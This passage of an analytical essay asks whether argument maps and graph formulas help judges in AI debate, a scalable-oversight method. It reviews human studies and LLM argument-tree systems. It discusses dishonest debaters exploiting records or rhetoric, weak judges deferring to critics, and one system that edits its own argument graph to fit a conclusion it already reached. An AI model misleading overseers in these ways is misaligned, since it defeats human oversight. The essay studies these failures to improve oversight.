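Intelligence analysts must weigh incomplete and sometimes deceptive evidence, much as a judge in an AI debate must. In *Critical Thinking in the Intelligence Community*, Lengbeyer (2014) recommends argument mapping to them, using an extended example about Iraq's nuclear activities around 2002. He adds that its value will depend on how it compares with rival methods. The same standard should apply to AI debate, because a map takes time that the judge could use in other ways.

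One rival, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, uses a table instead of a graph. Analysts list the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. They add up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely. Suppose five pieces of evidence get these ratings:

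- The bridge is sound: 2, 2, 2, 2, −2. The total that counts is −2.
- The bridge is damaged: 0, 0, 1, 0, −1. The total that counts is −1.

The method ranks "damaged" as more likely, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly fit "sound" and almost nothing points to damage.

The American and British governments recommended Analysis of Competing Hypotheses without good evidence that it worked. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested it on 50 British analysts, half of whom had just been trained in it. The analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each. Those who used the technique were better at telling which information was useful, but the others gave slightly more accurate probabilities.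 Organising evidence well therefore doesn't guarantee a better conclusion, particularly if the rule for combining the evidence is bad.

Mandel and colleagues did improve accuracy by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging the answers of several analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%. This suggests that having several judges decide an AI debate separately and combining their answers could be an easier alternative to better diagrams. Combining answers helps less if the judges all make the same mistake.

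Two larger projects came out of CREATE, a programme of IARPA, the research body of the US intelligence agencies. CREATE aimed to build software that teams of analysts could use to assess evidence and challenge assumptions together. One of the projects was SWARM, in which professional analysts worked in groups on an online platform with a new technique called Contending Analyses. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) reports that their reports were much better reasoned than those they produced with their usual methods (d = 1.37). The study did not test argument maps, and it does not separate the effect of group work from that of the structured technique.

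The other project, BARD, did use a graph. In a Bayesian network, each node is something that can be true or false, or can take one of several values, and an arrow between two nodes means that one depends directly on the other. Users enter probabilities for each node given the nodes that point to it, and the software computes how new evidence changes the other probabilities. Unlike a plain argument graph, the network can represent two pieces of evidence that share a source. Suppose the bridge has a 50% chance of being sound, and a diver's report is right 80% of the time whether or not the bridge is sound. One favourable report raises the probability that the bridge is sound to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. If the second diver copied the first, the probability stays at 80%.

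In *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), Korb, Nyberg and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people to work in teams with BARD or alone with ordinary office software. They asked the 25 teams and 58 individuals to solve three problems over five weeks, including one about evidence that is not independent. Markers gave points for correct answers and for the reasons behind them. The teams scored 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher than the individuals, depending on the problem.

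Teamwork alone could account for much of this. About five people per team took part each week, and a team could submit its best individual report. If five people no better than the solo workers each wrote a report and always submitted the best one, their scores would average about 1.16 standard deviations above the solo workers' average, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Teams also received different training from the solo workers, and about half of the participants in each condition dropped out. The intelligence agencies' own test of the CREATE systems lost so many volunteers that the organisers stopped it early.

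An earlier experiment is more informative about the graph itself. People who worked alone with BARD's network software beat a comparison group by 0.8 standard deviations, although that group had no special training in probability. The test problems also supplied the probabilities, so users had to arrange them correctly and the software could do the arithmetic. This result supports giving a judge a program to combine judgements that are already fairly good, but the program would help much less if the judge had no idea how likely the invoice is to be genuine.

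### Reading someone else's map

Dwyer also ran experiments that put readers in a position closer to a debate judge's. The first randomly assigned 400 students in Galway to read an argument about whether computers can think, either as text or as a map. Both versions contained the same claims. The students had ten minutes to study their version, gave it back, and then filled in missing reasons and objections from memory. They also had to say whether each of 12 claims from the argument supported or opposed the main one.

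A second experiment compared students in a lecture hall with students in separate booths. In a third, students had 15 minutes to study an argument about the biological causes of aggression, and they repeated the memory test a week later. The maps showed reasons in green and objections in red. The table gives average scores.

| Argument and setting | Recall: text | Recall: map | Understanding: text | Understanding: map |
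|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 30 claims | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Computers, 50 claims | 2.8 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Computers, 30 claims, lecture hall | 5.8 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Computers, 30 claims, booths | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Aggression, 30 claims | 7.8 | 10.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Aggression, 50 claims | 5.3 | 6.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Aggression, 30 claims, a week later | 6.3 | 7.6 | not tested | not tested |
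| Aggression, 50 claims, a week later | 3.9 | 4.1 | not tested | not tested |

Recall was scored out of 28 for the computer argument and out of 24 for the aggression argument. Understanding was scored out of 12, and guessing would give 6.

In every comparison, people who read a map remembered more immediately afterwards, but the difference was no longer significant after a week. Maps made no significant difference to understanding, where scores were very low in both groups. The average in the first experiment was 6.8, which is what students would get if they knew one or two answers and guessed the rest.

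The understanding test is more relevant to debate than the memory test, because the students had to work out the same kind of relationship as a judge in the bridge dispute, who has to see that the diver's report helps A even though it attacks B. Colour may have misled some students if replies to objections were red, since those replies helped the main claim. Students who read a map without colours scored 6.9 on the shorter argument, which was between the scores for the colour map and the text, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Dwyer suggests that people may need training in analysing arguments before maps improve their understanding.

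The students had to answer after giving the map back, but a debate judge could keep the map on screen, so the advantage in recall matters less for debate. The experiment also didn't test whether readers would do better on the understanding questions if they could trace the arrows while answering.

Cullen and Sharma, in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, tested whether maps make people fairer to arguments they dislike. Online participants in North America read an argument for a wall on the US border with Mexico, either as prose or as a map. Among those who read prose, opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did. Among those who read the map, prior opinion no longer predicted the rating in this way, and opponents rated the argument higher than opponents who read prose did (d = 0.63). A third version looked like a map, but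 its claims were jumbled and formed no argument. It did no better than prose, so the map's effect was not simply due to participants being impressed by a diagram.

Opponents who read the real map also moved slightly towards supporting the wall, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.06 for those who read prose. Whether this is good news for debate depends on why they moved. The map may have helped people notice a reasonable argument that they would otherwise have dismissed. Mapping may also make any orderly argument seem more intelligent, including one with a false premise. The pilot used one argument on one topic, so it can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would map several sound arguments and several flawed ones, then check whether readers get better at telling them apart.

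### An untrained judge with a finished map

An untrained judge given a finished map will probably remember more of the argument in the short term than if they had read it in prose, and may be more open to a conclusion they dislike. These reading experiments do not show that the judge will better understand how each claim affects the answer, and none measured whether map readers reach correct verdicts more often. Even Dwyer's students had heard a lecture explaining argument maps, and the Belgrade students who followed formal principles better with graphs had taken a tutorial.

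People who worked with the argument structure themselves gained the most, often over weeks and with feedback or software. These results don't justify promising the same gains to someone who looks at a map for ten minutes. Judges could be trained, but 66 hours of problem sets is realistic only for a small panel that judges many debates. BARD's teams started with two hours of online lessons, which would be easier to require.

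Designers can also make a tree of attacks easier to read by having software mark each claim with its effect on the main answer, so that the diver's report appears as a point for reopening the bridge. They can ask the judge a few questions like Dwyer's before accepting a verdict, and explain the map again if the judge is guessing.

The problem of map size is harder to fix. In the first experiment, students who read a colour map scored 7.9 for recall when it had 30 claims but 5.1 when it had 50, and a typical Kialo discussion has more than 50. A judge would therefore need to see a large map in parts, and someone would have to choose which parts. Researchers with no stake in the answer made the maps in the experiments. If a debater makes the map or chooses what to show first, a judge who finds mapped arguments more intelligent may be easier to mislead.

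## Language-model systems that build and score argument trees

Software can do some of the reading when a map of 50 claims is too much for a judge. Since 2024, researchers have built systems in which a language model writes an argument tree and a formula computes the verdict from it. Most of these systems check factual claims or answer exam questions, so researchers can easily measure how accurate they are and whether the tree contributes to that accuracy.

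### Four stages

The systems differ in detail but mostly go through the same four stages.

| Stage | What the language model does | What a formula or fixed rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Writes arguments for and against the claim, and sometimes replies to them | Limits the depth and width of the tree |
| Assess | Gives each argument a base strength | Usually nothing, though some systems turn comparisons into strengths |
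| Apply a semantics | Nothing | Works out final strengths from the leaves to the root |
| Decide | Usually nothing | Accepts a claim above a cut-off, or picks the strongest of several answers |

The last two stages always give the same verdict for the same tree and base strengths. The first two stages can give different results each time, and any mistake the model makes in them becomes an input to the calculation.

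*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) uses grounded semantics, which is not numerical, to settle disputes between several copies of a model that have recorded the same events for different purposes, such as managing risk or keeping a client happy. Each copy proposes an answer to a question and may attack the other answers, and a program computes which proposals survive. If they all attack each other, none survives, and the system reports the disagreement instead of picking a winner. The system is only a proof of concept, and Sadowski and Chudziak regard the reliability of the model-written attacks as the central open problem.

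### Argumentative large language models

The best-known system of this kind is ArgLLM, from *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. It works as follows:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. It may decline if it finds no convincing argument.
2. In the larger version, it then does the same for each of those two arguments, which makes seven nodes including the claim.
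3. The model states, as a percentage, how compelling a case each argument makes for or against the node above it. This one number has to cover both whether the argument is true and whether it is relevant.
4. The claim itself starts either at 0.5 or at the model's own estimate.
5. DF-QuAD computes the final strength, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

With one supporter of strength s and one attacker of strength a, and s at least as large as a, DF-QuAD simplifies to

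σ = τ + (1 − τ)(s − a).

The paper's first example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model scored the supporting argument, that his works were once controversial, at 0.85 and the opposing argument, that precise records are lacking, at 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, so ArgLLM answered "true", whereas the same model had answered "false" when asked directly. But the formula gives 0.75 only if the claim started at about 0.71, so the claim was already above the cut-off for "true", and the two arguments raised it by only about 0.04.

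In the wider results, most of the accuracy also seems to come from the model's initial estimate of the claim. The paper tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims and an eighth on the medical set only, for 22 combinations of model and claim set. In the smaller tree, starting the claim at the model's own estimate was more accurate than starting it at 0.5 in 21 of them. Compared with asking the model how confident it was, the estimate plus the two arguments was more accurate in 10 combinations, equally accurate in 6 and less accurate in 6. GPT-4o, the strongest model, got 82% of the medical claims right from its confidence alone, 83% with the arguments added, and 74% when the claim started at 0.5.

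The trees are also too small to represent the bridge dispute. Each node can have only one attacker, so a tree could include B or D as an attacker of A, but not both. The smaller version has no replies, so it could not include C as a reply to B.

ArgLLM adds a way for a user to contest the verdict. In one example, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because it had given the opposing argument a strength of 0.9. A user who spots the bad reasoning in that argument can lower its strength to 0.5, which changes the label to true. The paper proves that under DF-QuAD, which is monotonic on trees, such changes never move the score in the opposite direction to the one intended. In the bridge dispute, for instance, raising the strength of C or E can never lower A's score.

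### Comparing arguments in pairs

A model that scores each argument separately may not use the same scale every time. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, therefore have a judge model compare every supporting argument with every opposing one and say which is more persuasive. They convert the results into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank players from the games they win. It gives each argument a strength θ such that

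P(a beats b) = θ(a) / (θ(a) + θ(b)).

The strengths of all the arguments under one node add up to 1. ART averages each of these strengths with a separately judged strength for the same argument and uses the result as input to DF-QuAD.

The averaging matters because a comparison between two bad arguments still has a winner. In a single comparison between "the bridge looks solid" and "the engineer looked tired", one gets a θ of 1 and the other 0, although neither gives the town much information.

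The table shows the percentage of claims that Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, got right with each method. The trees have one supporter and one attacker per node.

| Claims | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | ArgLLM, one level | ART, one level | ArgLLM, two levels | ART, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 76.0 | 74.3 | 67.7 | 69.0 | 67.1 | 56.0 |
| General knowledge | 81.0 | 82.4 | 68.4 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
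| Common misconceptions | 81.6 | 83.6 | 68.4 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 63.0 |

ART beat ArgLLM with one level of arguments, but answering directly beat both. When smaller models wrote the arguments, ART beat those models' direct answers in 11 of 12 cases. However, Llama 70B judged those arguments, and it was more accurate answering directly than in any of the ART tests. AI debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the debaters, but here the judge knew more, so these results provide little evidence about how well debate serves that purpose.

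The drop at two levels is more worrying, because a tree needs at least two levels to represent an answered objection. Wadhwa and colleagues describe ART as robust to changes in the tree's height, but with two levels it did worse than ArgLLM for all five models on all three sets. A method that works only with one level weighs pros and cons, which is useful but leaves out reinstatement.

### Splitting claims and looking things up

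ArgLLM and ART rely on what a model learned in training. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the graph from retrieved documents and applies a gradual semantics to it. The paper reports strong accuracy on two fact-checking benchmarks. Using documents should also make a node easier to contest, because a user can check it against the source document.

*ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that expands the tree where evidence is weak. The system searches encyclopedias, academic papers, fact-checking sites and social media, then scores each claim for veracity (the probability that it is true) and reliability (how well the evidence supports that judgement). If reliability is below 0.7, a model splits the claim into two to four sub-claims, for instance about who was involved or where it happened, and the system searches for evidence on each. It always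 splits the main claim at least once. It stops when the verdict on the main claim is clear enough or has stopped changing, or after 20 rounds.

The second score improves on a single number because a veracity of 0.5 might mean either that nobody has inspected the bridge or that a diver and a sonar survey disagree about it. If the town knows its evidence is thin, it can order an inspection.

ToE had the best accuracy in six of eight comparisons with earlier methods. Its largest lead was on false claims that the researchers had made more convincing or backed with planted documents, where it got 64% right and the next best method got 40%. Every claim in that set was false, though, so a system that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Each trial used only 50 claims, so the leads of just four points in some other comparisons could easily be chance.

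In a smaller test with 30 claims, removing the search for opposing evidence cut accuracy from 80% to 63%. Removing social media cut it by the same amount, so the test doesn't show that opposing evidence is especially valuable.

ToE loses some transparency in return, because it combines the scores of the sub-claims with a trained neural network instead of a published formula. A user can read the tree and its evidence but cannot calculate the combined score by hand.

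### Choosing between several answers

*ARGORA* handles questions with more than one possible answer. Three copies of a model, acting as experts, each propose an answer and discuss the others' proposals. The system builds one tree per proposal, drops arguments worded too much like existing ones, and picks the answer whose root ends up strongest.

With GPT-4o mini, ARGORA scored 88.2% on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 82.6% for the best simpler method. It scored 81.6% on medical questions, slightly below the 82.2% from a majority vote of three direct answers, and was also marginally behind a vote on graduate-level science. The paper also reports that on six of seven benchmarks, the arguments changed the leading answer from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. This is better evidence that the arguments help than overall accuracy is, because it compares the answers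 before and after the formula takes the arguments into account.

ARGORA can also override its own graph. The model that ran the discussion reads a summary of it without the scores and rates its confidence in each answer. If it is confident enough in an answer other than the graph's winner, the system looks for a single link whose removal would make that answer win. With DF-QuAD, the override changed accuracy by at most half a point, though with another scoring formula it added about two points on one benchmark. I would leave it out of a debate format because it edits the argument to fit a conclusion the model reached some other way, which defeats the purpose of showing the argument.

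### Trees that steer the debate

A tree can also help decide what debaters discuss next. In *Tree-of-Debate* (Kargupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a model plays two debaters, each representing a scientific paper, who argue over which paper made the better contribution. Before each round, each side collects passages from its own paper, including some that respond to the other side's claims. A moderator picks subtopics, and on each one the sides present a case, respond and revise.

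A branch closes only if it reaches the maximum depth or if the moderator then judges that the arguments have not progressed, no useful question remains unanswered and one side has clearly won. In the bridge dispute, the question of who paid the engineer would stay open until someone produced the invoice. Irving and colleagues' original design lets the debaters decide whether to close a branch, and they may drop it for good.

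Tree-of-Debate produces a written comparison of the two papers, with no overall winner. Five researchers rated comparisons of 100 pairs of papers they knew well. Tree-of-Debate scored 93 out of 100 for how well it explained the similarities and differences between papers with different methods, and 97 for papers on different tasks. The better of two ordinary summarising methods scored 76 and 79. When Kargupta and colleagues merged all the subtopics into one discussion, the scores fell to 68 and 72, below the ordinary summaries, so the benefit depended on debating the subtopics separately. Debating in more depth caused a different problem, because when the papers had no more evidence on a narrow point, the debaters started proposing new studies and methods.

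Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, built TreeDebater for timed competitive debates. It uses two kinds of tree. Before the debate, a rehearsal tree predicts objections and replies and scores each argument by

strength = own score − γ × (strength of the best reply),

where γ reduces the weight of replies further down. Since only the best reply counts, ten feeble objections do no more harm than one, which avoids the padding problem in DF-QuAD.

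During the debate, a second tree records every claim and marks it "proposed" or "attacked". Each attack becomes a new node under its target, so an attack with nothing beneath it is unanswered. The system uses this record to choose whether to make a new claim, reinforce an old one, attack or rebut. A judge could use the same record to see that Alice had never answered D. The label "attacked" alone would not show this, because it stays the same after a successful reply.

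Listeners voted before and after full debates between TreeDebater and an earlier system. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, TreeDebater won the larger swing of opinion 46% of the time and the earlier system 13%, with the rest tied. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 40% and 30%. The two comparisons used only four and seven motions respectively, with three listeners per debate. More importantly, the figures measure persuasion on motions that had no correct answers, and a better record of the debate could help a dishonest debater as much as an honest one.

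### Who looks for the best attack

In AI debate, each debater wins only by beating the other, so it has an incentive to look for the strongest objections to its opponent's case. In ArgLLM, one model writes both sides and scores them, and nothing rewards it for finding an objection that would change its conclusion. If the model wrongly treats a claim as true, it may write a weak objection and then correctly score that objection as weak.

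ART uses a separate judge to score arguments, but one model still searches for and writes the arguments on both sides. Accuracy rose when Llama 70B judged the smaller models' arguments, from 68.2% to 75.6% for one model on common misconceptions. Llama 70B was also much more capable than those models, so the gain may have nothing to do with the judge's independence. Tree-of-Debate gives the two sides different papers, so each has some material the other lacks, but the same model argues both sides and moderates.

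ArgLLM, ART, ARGORA and TreeDebater all use existing models without training them to compete. An obvious next step would be to train two debaters against each other and have them build the argument tree.

### When every score is too high

A model's scores are well calibrated if, for example, the claims it scores at 0.8 are true about 80% of the time. Poor calibration can make a tree useless without any visible error. If a model gives 0.9 to nearly everything it writes, the supporting and attacking arguments cancel out under DF-QuAD and the claim keeps its starting strength, so the verdict is just the model's first guess.

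Recent models still have this problem. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely it was that an AI agent had completed its task. On a set of office tasks that agents completed 39% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was off by 58 percentage points on average.

Their remedy is to divide "the agent succeeded" into claims that must all be true, have a model score each one separately against the agent's record, and multiply the scores. In a test on 495 records with a smaller model, asking the model to think in terms of sub-claims gave an average error of 0.38. Having it build a graph of the claims but still give one overall score lowered the error only slightly, to 0.35, while scoring the claims separately and multiplying lowered it to 0.10.

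Multiplication might account for part of this improvement, since it lowers any set of overconfident scores. Ten claims at 0.95 multiply to 0.60. Consistent with that explanation, the method was no better than the first one at distinguishing successes from failures. But King and colleagues report that the advantage survives a standard correction for overconfidence, so multiplication probably doesn't explain all of it. In their graphs, evidence from the agent's record can count against a claim, but one claim cannot attack another. Multiplying would also not suit a claim supported by several independent reasons.

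### Finding and changing the node that decided the case

ArgLLM's designers call its explanations faithful because the arguments and their scores determine the verdict. This is true of the calculation, and it is an advantage over a model's written reasoning, which may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. But the scores the calculation starts from have no such explanation. A user can see that the argument that Kepler was controversial scored 0.85 and supported the claim, but not why the model rated it so highly as evidence of a ban in Spain.

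The user can, however, disagree with that specific number. In a large tree, it is hard to know which number to check. ARGORA addresses this by deleting each link in turn and recomputing the score. In the bridge dispute with a confirmed invoice, this identifies the invoice's strength as the number to check, as the sensitivities of Yin and colleagues did. If the invoice turns out to be for another job, the user can lower its strength and the verdict updates immediately.

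Deleting one link at a time can miss a decisive point that has a backup. If Alice also has a bank statement that proves the county paid, removing either document changes nothing, because the other still defeats D. Both would get an influence of zero, although A depends on having at least one of them. Testing pairs of links would catch this, but it would take many more calculations.

Neither the ArgLLM paper nor the ARGORA paper tests these features on people. A user who knows the subject will probably find it easier to correct one score than to argue with a paragraph, but a judge who knows less than the debaters may not know which scores are wrong and could just as easily change a correct one.

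## Free text or graph: what judges do with each

A judge who can't tell which scores in a tree are wrong might do better to ignore the tree and read the debate. In Irving and colleagues' original design, the judge reads only a transcript. Few experiments compare the two formats directly, but several show how well judges do with text alone.

### Following the structure of a plain transcript

Sanayei and colleagues tested whether language models can work out the structure of a debate without being given its graph. They took debates that people had turned into graphs, removed the links and listed the arguments in their original order. Four models then ranked the arguments in each debate from strongest to weakest. The ranking treated as correct came from applying QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, to the full graph. The rankings were compared by rank correlation, where 1 means an exact match and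 0 means no relationship.

Nineteen of the debates were short ones from DebatePedia, an online collection of pros and cons, and the other three were the acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*. The DebatePedia debates averaged 13 arguments, and the acts had 39, 33 and 11. The table gives the average correlation for the four models.

| What the prompt added | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
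|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Three solved examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| An instruction to list the links first | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| The instruction and three examples with the links worked out | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The models ranked arguments more like the formula did when they first had to list the links, which is something like writing out a graph. This helped at least as much as showing them three solved examples. The models did worse on long debates. With the best prompt, the correlation was 0.43 for the shortest act and about 0.3 for the other two.

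The models often got the links wrong. Sanayei and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a model finds every link, labels each one correctly as an attack or a support, and adds no false ones. Without examples, the models averaged 0.31 on DebatePedia and 0.36 on the play. With three worked examples, they averaged 0.71 and 0.56. A model that scores 0.71 could still easily reach a wrong verdict. The bridge dispute has four links, and a model with an independent 70% chance of finding each one finds all four only 24% of the time. If it misses the link from E to D, A loses under any of Dung's rules.

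The order of the arguments also affected the rankings. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments, Llama 3 70B's correlation using the best prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. QuAD gives the same ranking whatever order the arguments are in. Some of the drop may occur because a shuffled conversation is hard to follow, as it would be for a person.

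These results are little evidence about current models, because all four models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. The test also has a problem that newer models would not fix. It took the QuAD formula's rankings as the right answers, and every argument started at 0.5. A sensible model would rank a worthless argument low even if nobody had attacked it, and the test would count that as a mistake. Sanayei and colleagues defend QuAD partly by citing the Belgrade experiment on students, but those students followed such principles much less often when they had only the text. The low correlations therefore show that the models did not reproduce QuAD from prose, which a good judge might not do either.

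### The same arguments in both formats

Han and colleagues made a more direct comparison in November 2026, using 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of real debates. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played each speaker and wrote one argument for or against the proposed outcome. In the two-level version, it also wrote one supporting and one attacking argument per speaker, each responding to one of the first arguments, so a debate with four speakers had 12 arguments below the main claim.

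Several methods then predicted the outcome. One used a decision model, which assigns a probability to each answer in a fixed set instead of writing text. The formula was DF-QuAD with a separate weight for each link.

| What decided | Input | Correct, one level | Correct, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Original debate | 74.38% | – |
| Decision model | Original debate | 76.99% | – |
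| Language model | Written arguments as text | 75.07% | 73.92% |
| Language model | Arguments, links, scores and the decision model's estimate | 74.84% | 75.07% |
| Formula | The same graph, scores and estimate | 78.32% | 78.41% |
| ArgLLM | Arguments it wrote for and against the outcome | 65.69% | 64.64% |

The graph made little difference when the judge was a language model. The judge with the graph got about 5 fewer cases right than the judge with the text when there was one level of arguments, and about 25 more when there were two. These results would be weak evidence for graphs even if the graph were the only difference, but the judge with the graph also received the decision model's estimate. That estimate alone was right 76.99% of the time, so the judge would have done better by copying it.

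With the same inputs, the formula got about 73 more cases right than the judge with the two-level graph. But most of its advantage over the text judge also came from the estimate. When the main claim started at 0.5 instead of at the estimate, accuracy fell by 3.66 points to 74.75%, less than a point above the text judge, which had no estimate either. The formula helped most when the decision model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, the formula corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

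ArgLLM's poor result shows how much the source of the arguments matters. When Han and colleagues gave their own method a neutral start and one combined score per argument, as in ArgLLM, it still got 72.37% right. Its remaining lead of almost 8 points over ArgLLM probably comes mainly from building the graph around what the speakers had argued. Simply counting the speakers on each side got 71.82%.

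All these percentages need care, because "correct" mostly meant predicting who won. The six collections recorded whether a reply changed someone's mind online, which side won a debate (in two collections), which side gained more of a live audience, whether the petitioner won at the US Supreme Court, and what Wikipedia editors decided to do with an article. None of these outcomes shows which side was telling the truth. In a debate on accepting performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the side in favour gained 19 points of audience support. The formula's output moved from 0.385 to 0.526, which correctly predicted the result but doesn't show that sport should accept the drugs. A judge tested this way would also be marked correct for siding with a liar who won over the audience.

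Han and colleagues also tested fact-checking, where the labels do concern truth, and there the formula no longer led overall. Each question came with ten passages from documents. A language model that read the passages got 78.23%, 78.00% and 83.00% right on three sets of questions. A formula applied to a graph of the same evidence got 69.51%, 76.38% and 84.00%. The passages were not a debate, and the formula was a version of quadratic energy instead of DF-QuAD, so the comparison with the earlier test isn't exact. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a method that predicts winners will also find the truth.

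### What judges gain from an ordinary debate

Other recent experiments used questions with known answers but showed judges only text, so they didn't test whether a graph is better. They do show which parts of a debate help a judge, and a graph should at least keep those parts.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. In consultancy, the usual comparison, only the model that gave the answer defended it. Debate raised the judge's score for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no measurable difference for the other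 two pairs.

The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain. For the three pairs that benefited, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who also read the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. One level of attacks was therefore enough, whereas A would lose the bridge dispute without the replies C and E. This is likely because a judge can test an objection to a computer program by working through the critic's counterexample, but nobody can test D without seeing the county's accounts. Rebuttals probably matter more when the judge cannot check an objection alone.

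In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken. In one pair, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but only 16% to 31% under debate. A graph might also lead judges to check less, because an arrow marked "attack" can look like a finding when it is only the critic's claim.

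People seem to gain from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, but it still finished about 9 points ahead.

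Among model judges without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. Model judges reached 69.8% after debate, or 78.5% when the prompt gave them the background and beliefs of a particular kind of person.

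Carro and colleagues found that combining several people's verdicts, with more weight given to confident ones, improved accuracy more than the debate alone did. The accuracy of the combined verdicts rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. Any benefit from a graph should therefore be compared with the benefit of adding a few more judges.

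Another approach is to have the debaters collaborate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its answer for five rounds. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer. Weak judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after collaboration, 57.0% after reading two independent defences, 49.2% after debate, and 19.6% with no help.

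One of the two answers was always right, so guessing between them would have scored 50%, and debate did no better than that. The judge also contributed very little in the collaborative version. The models reached agreement in nearly every case, and in a check with one of the judges, it accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The models agreed on a wrong answer in about a third of cases, and the judge almost never rejected it. Always backing the stronger of the two models would have scored 64.6%, although a real judge might not know which model was stronger. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

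Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, but Alice and Bob are trying to win, so neither can be trusted to name the crux. A graph could help because the judge can use a sensitivity calculation like that of Yin and colleagues to find the point that affects the verdict most.

### What each format keeps and loses

A graph is most useful for showing dropped points. In a long transcript, the judge has to remember that Bob mentioned the builder's payment and notice that Alice never returned to it, whereas an accurate graph makes the missing reply visible at once.

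Text also leaves more room for rhetoric than a graph does. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) found that persuasive styles of argument shifted verdicts towards whichever side used them, right or wrong. Short, plainly worded boxes would remove much of that style, but Bob could still fill the screen with them.

Context is easier to lose in a graph than in free text. Vink and colleagues showed GroundWork, their software for building Toulmin-style graphs from documents, to a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. Each saw a guided demonstration in a session of about an hour. All four recognised the kinds of reasoning in the graphs, but they also said that an item's role in an argument doesn't determine how much weight it should get. The lawyer would give a Supreme Court ruling more weight than any number of lower-court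 rulings. The immunologist would discount a paper that had not been peer-reviewed, and the analyst worried about combining a text from 2026 with a diagram from 2019.

Counting the arrows for and against a claim can mislead, as one of Vink and colleagues' worked examples shows. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and the software finds 16 items in favour and 4 against. Twelve of the 16 come from studies in mice, and the one large trial in patients found no added benefit. The case for the drug depends on results in mice carrying over to people, an assumption that none of the documents states. A graph can give that assumption its own box, where a reader can challenge it, but someone first has to notice that the assumption is missing.

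Qualifications can also disappear when a paragraph becomes a box. If the engineer wrote "sound for light traffic until the spring inspection", a box that reads "the bridge is sound" leaves out two conditions that matter to the town. GroundWork has a separate type of box for qualifiers, but Vink and colleagues acknowledge that its support for conditional claims is limited.

A mistaken link in a graph does more harm than a misread sentence in a transcript, because a formula treats the link as certain. But anyone can point to a wrong link and correct it, while a reader who misunderstands a transcript leaves no record of the mistake. Drawing the links can also be part of learning the material. The analyst in Vink and colleagues' study described working through documents as a way to understand them, and feared losing some control if software took over. The study had only four participants and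 no comparison interface, so it is better evidence of what experts want than of whether graphs improve their conclusions.

### Keeping the text and adding structure

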